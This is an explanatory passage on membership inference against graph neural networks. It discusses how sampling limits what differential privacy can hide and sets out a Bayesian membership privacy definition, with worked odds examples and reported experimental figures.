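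How much an attack's success tells us about individuals depends on the non-members used to test it. If every patient from one region is a member and every non-member lives elsewhere, an attack can get a perfect score by recognising the region. In practice, many people in that region would not be in the data, and the same attack would wrongly classify them as members. The results are therefore strong evidence that differential privacy can't hide where a dataset came from, but weaker evidence that it fails to hide which of two similar neighbours took part.

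The distinction is harder to draw on a graph because a snowball sample follows friendships. Learning which part of the network the researcher sampled can narrow the search to a few dozen people.

### Bayesian membership privacy

Yıldırım and Khosla propose a definition that includes the sampling. Under *Bayesian membership privacy*, the attacker knows the whole graph, the correct classes and the way the trainer picks nodes, but not which nodes the trainer picked. The definition limits the odds of membership after the attacker has seen the model. For every node and every possible model,

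e^(−ε_L) ≤ Pr(member | model)/Pr(non-member | model) ≤ e^(ε_R).

These odds are the odds before the attack multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The right-hand limit restricts how sure the attacker can be that someone was a member, and the left-hand limit restricts how sure the attacker can be that someone was not. The two limits can differ because being left out of the data is often harmless. If the odds can never go above 9 to 1 in either direction, any attacker will be wrong about a node at least 10% of the time.

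Under this definition, no training method can bring ε_R below the logarithm of the highest odds of selection that the sampling creates. If a node has an 80% chance of selection, its odds are 4 to 1, so ε_R is at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39 even if the trainer releases pure noise. Farid is always selected, so no finite ε_R is possible in that case.

Noise can't change how likely a node was to enter the sample, which may be why it helped so little with snowball samples. For GCNs trained on a quarter of Cora and queried with all edges, noise in the last layer lowered the highest odds only from about 120:1 to about 80:1.

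Including the earlier odds has a drawback, because the hospital can't know what every attacker will have heard. Carla's likelihood ratio was over 2,000, but her odds of membership were only a little over 2 to 1 because so few residents were in the hospital's data. That corresponds to an ε_R of about 0.8, which sounds safe. But if a colleague of Carla's already thought there was an even chance that she had taken part, the same model would raise the odds to over 2,000 to 1.

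Yıldırım and Khosla therefore also estimate a version that limits the likelihood ratio alone, which for Carla would require an ε of at least 7.6. In their experiments, this estimate was usually much higher than ε_R because the nodes with the largest likelihood ratios tended to be rarely sampled. For the snowball samples just mentioned, without noise, it was 11, while ε_R was 4.8. An auditor who reported only ε_R would miss how much the model reveals about people who were unlikely to be in the data.

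So far, the definition is a way to measure leakage. Yıldırım and Khosla leave it to future work to develop training methods that can guarantee a chosen ε_R in advance.
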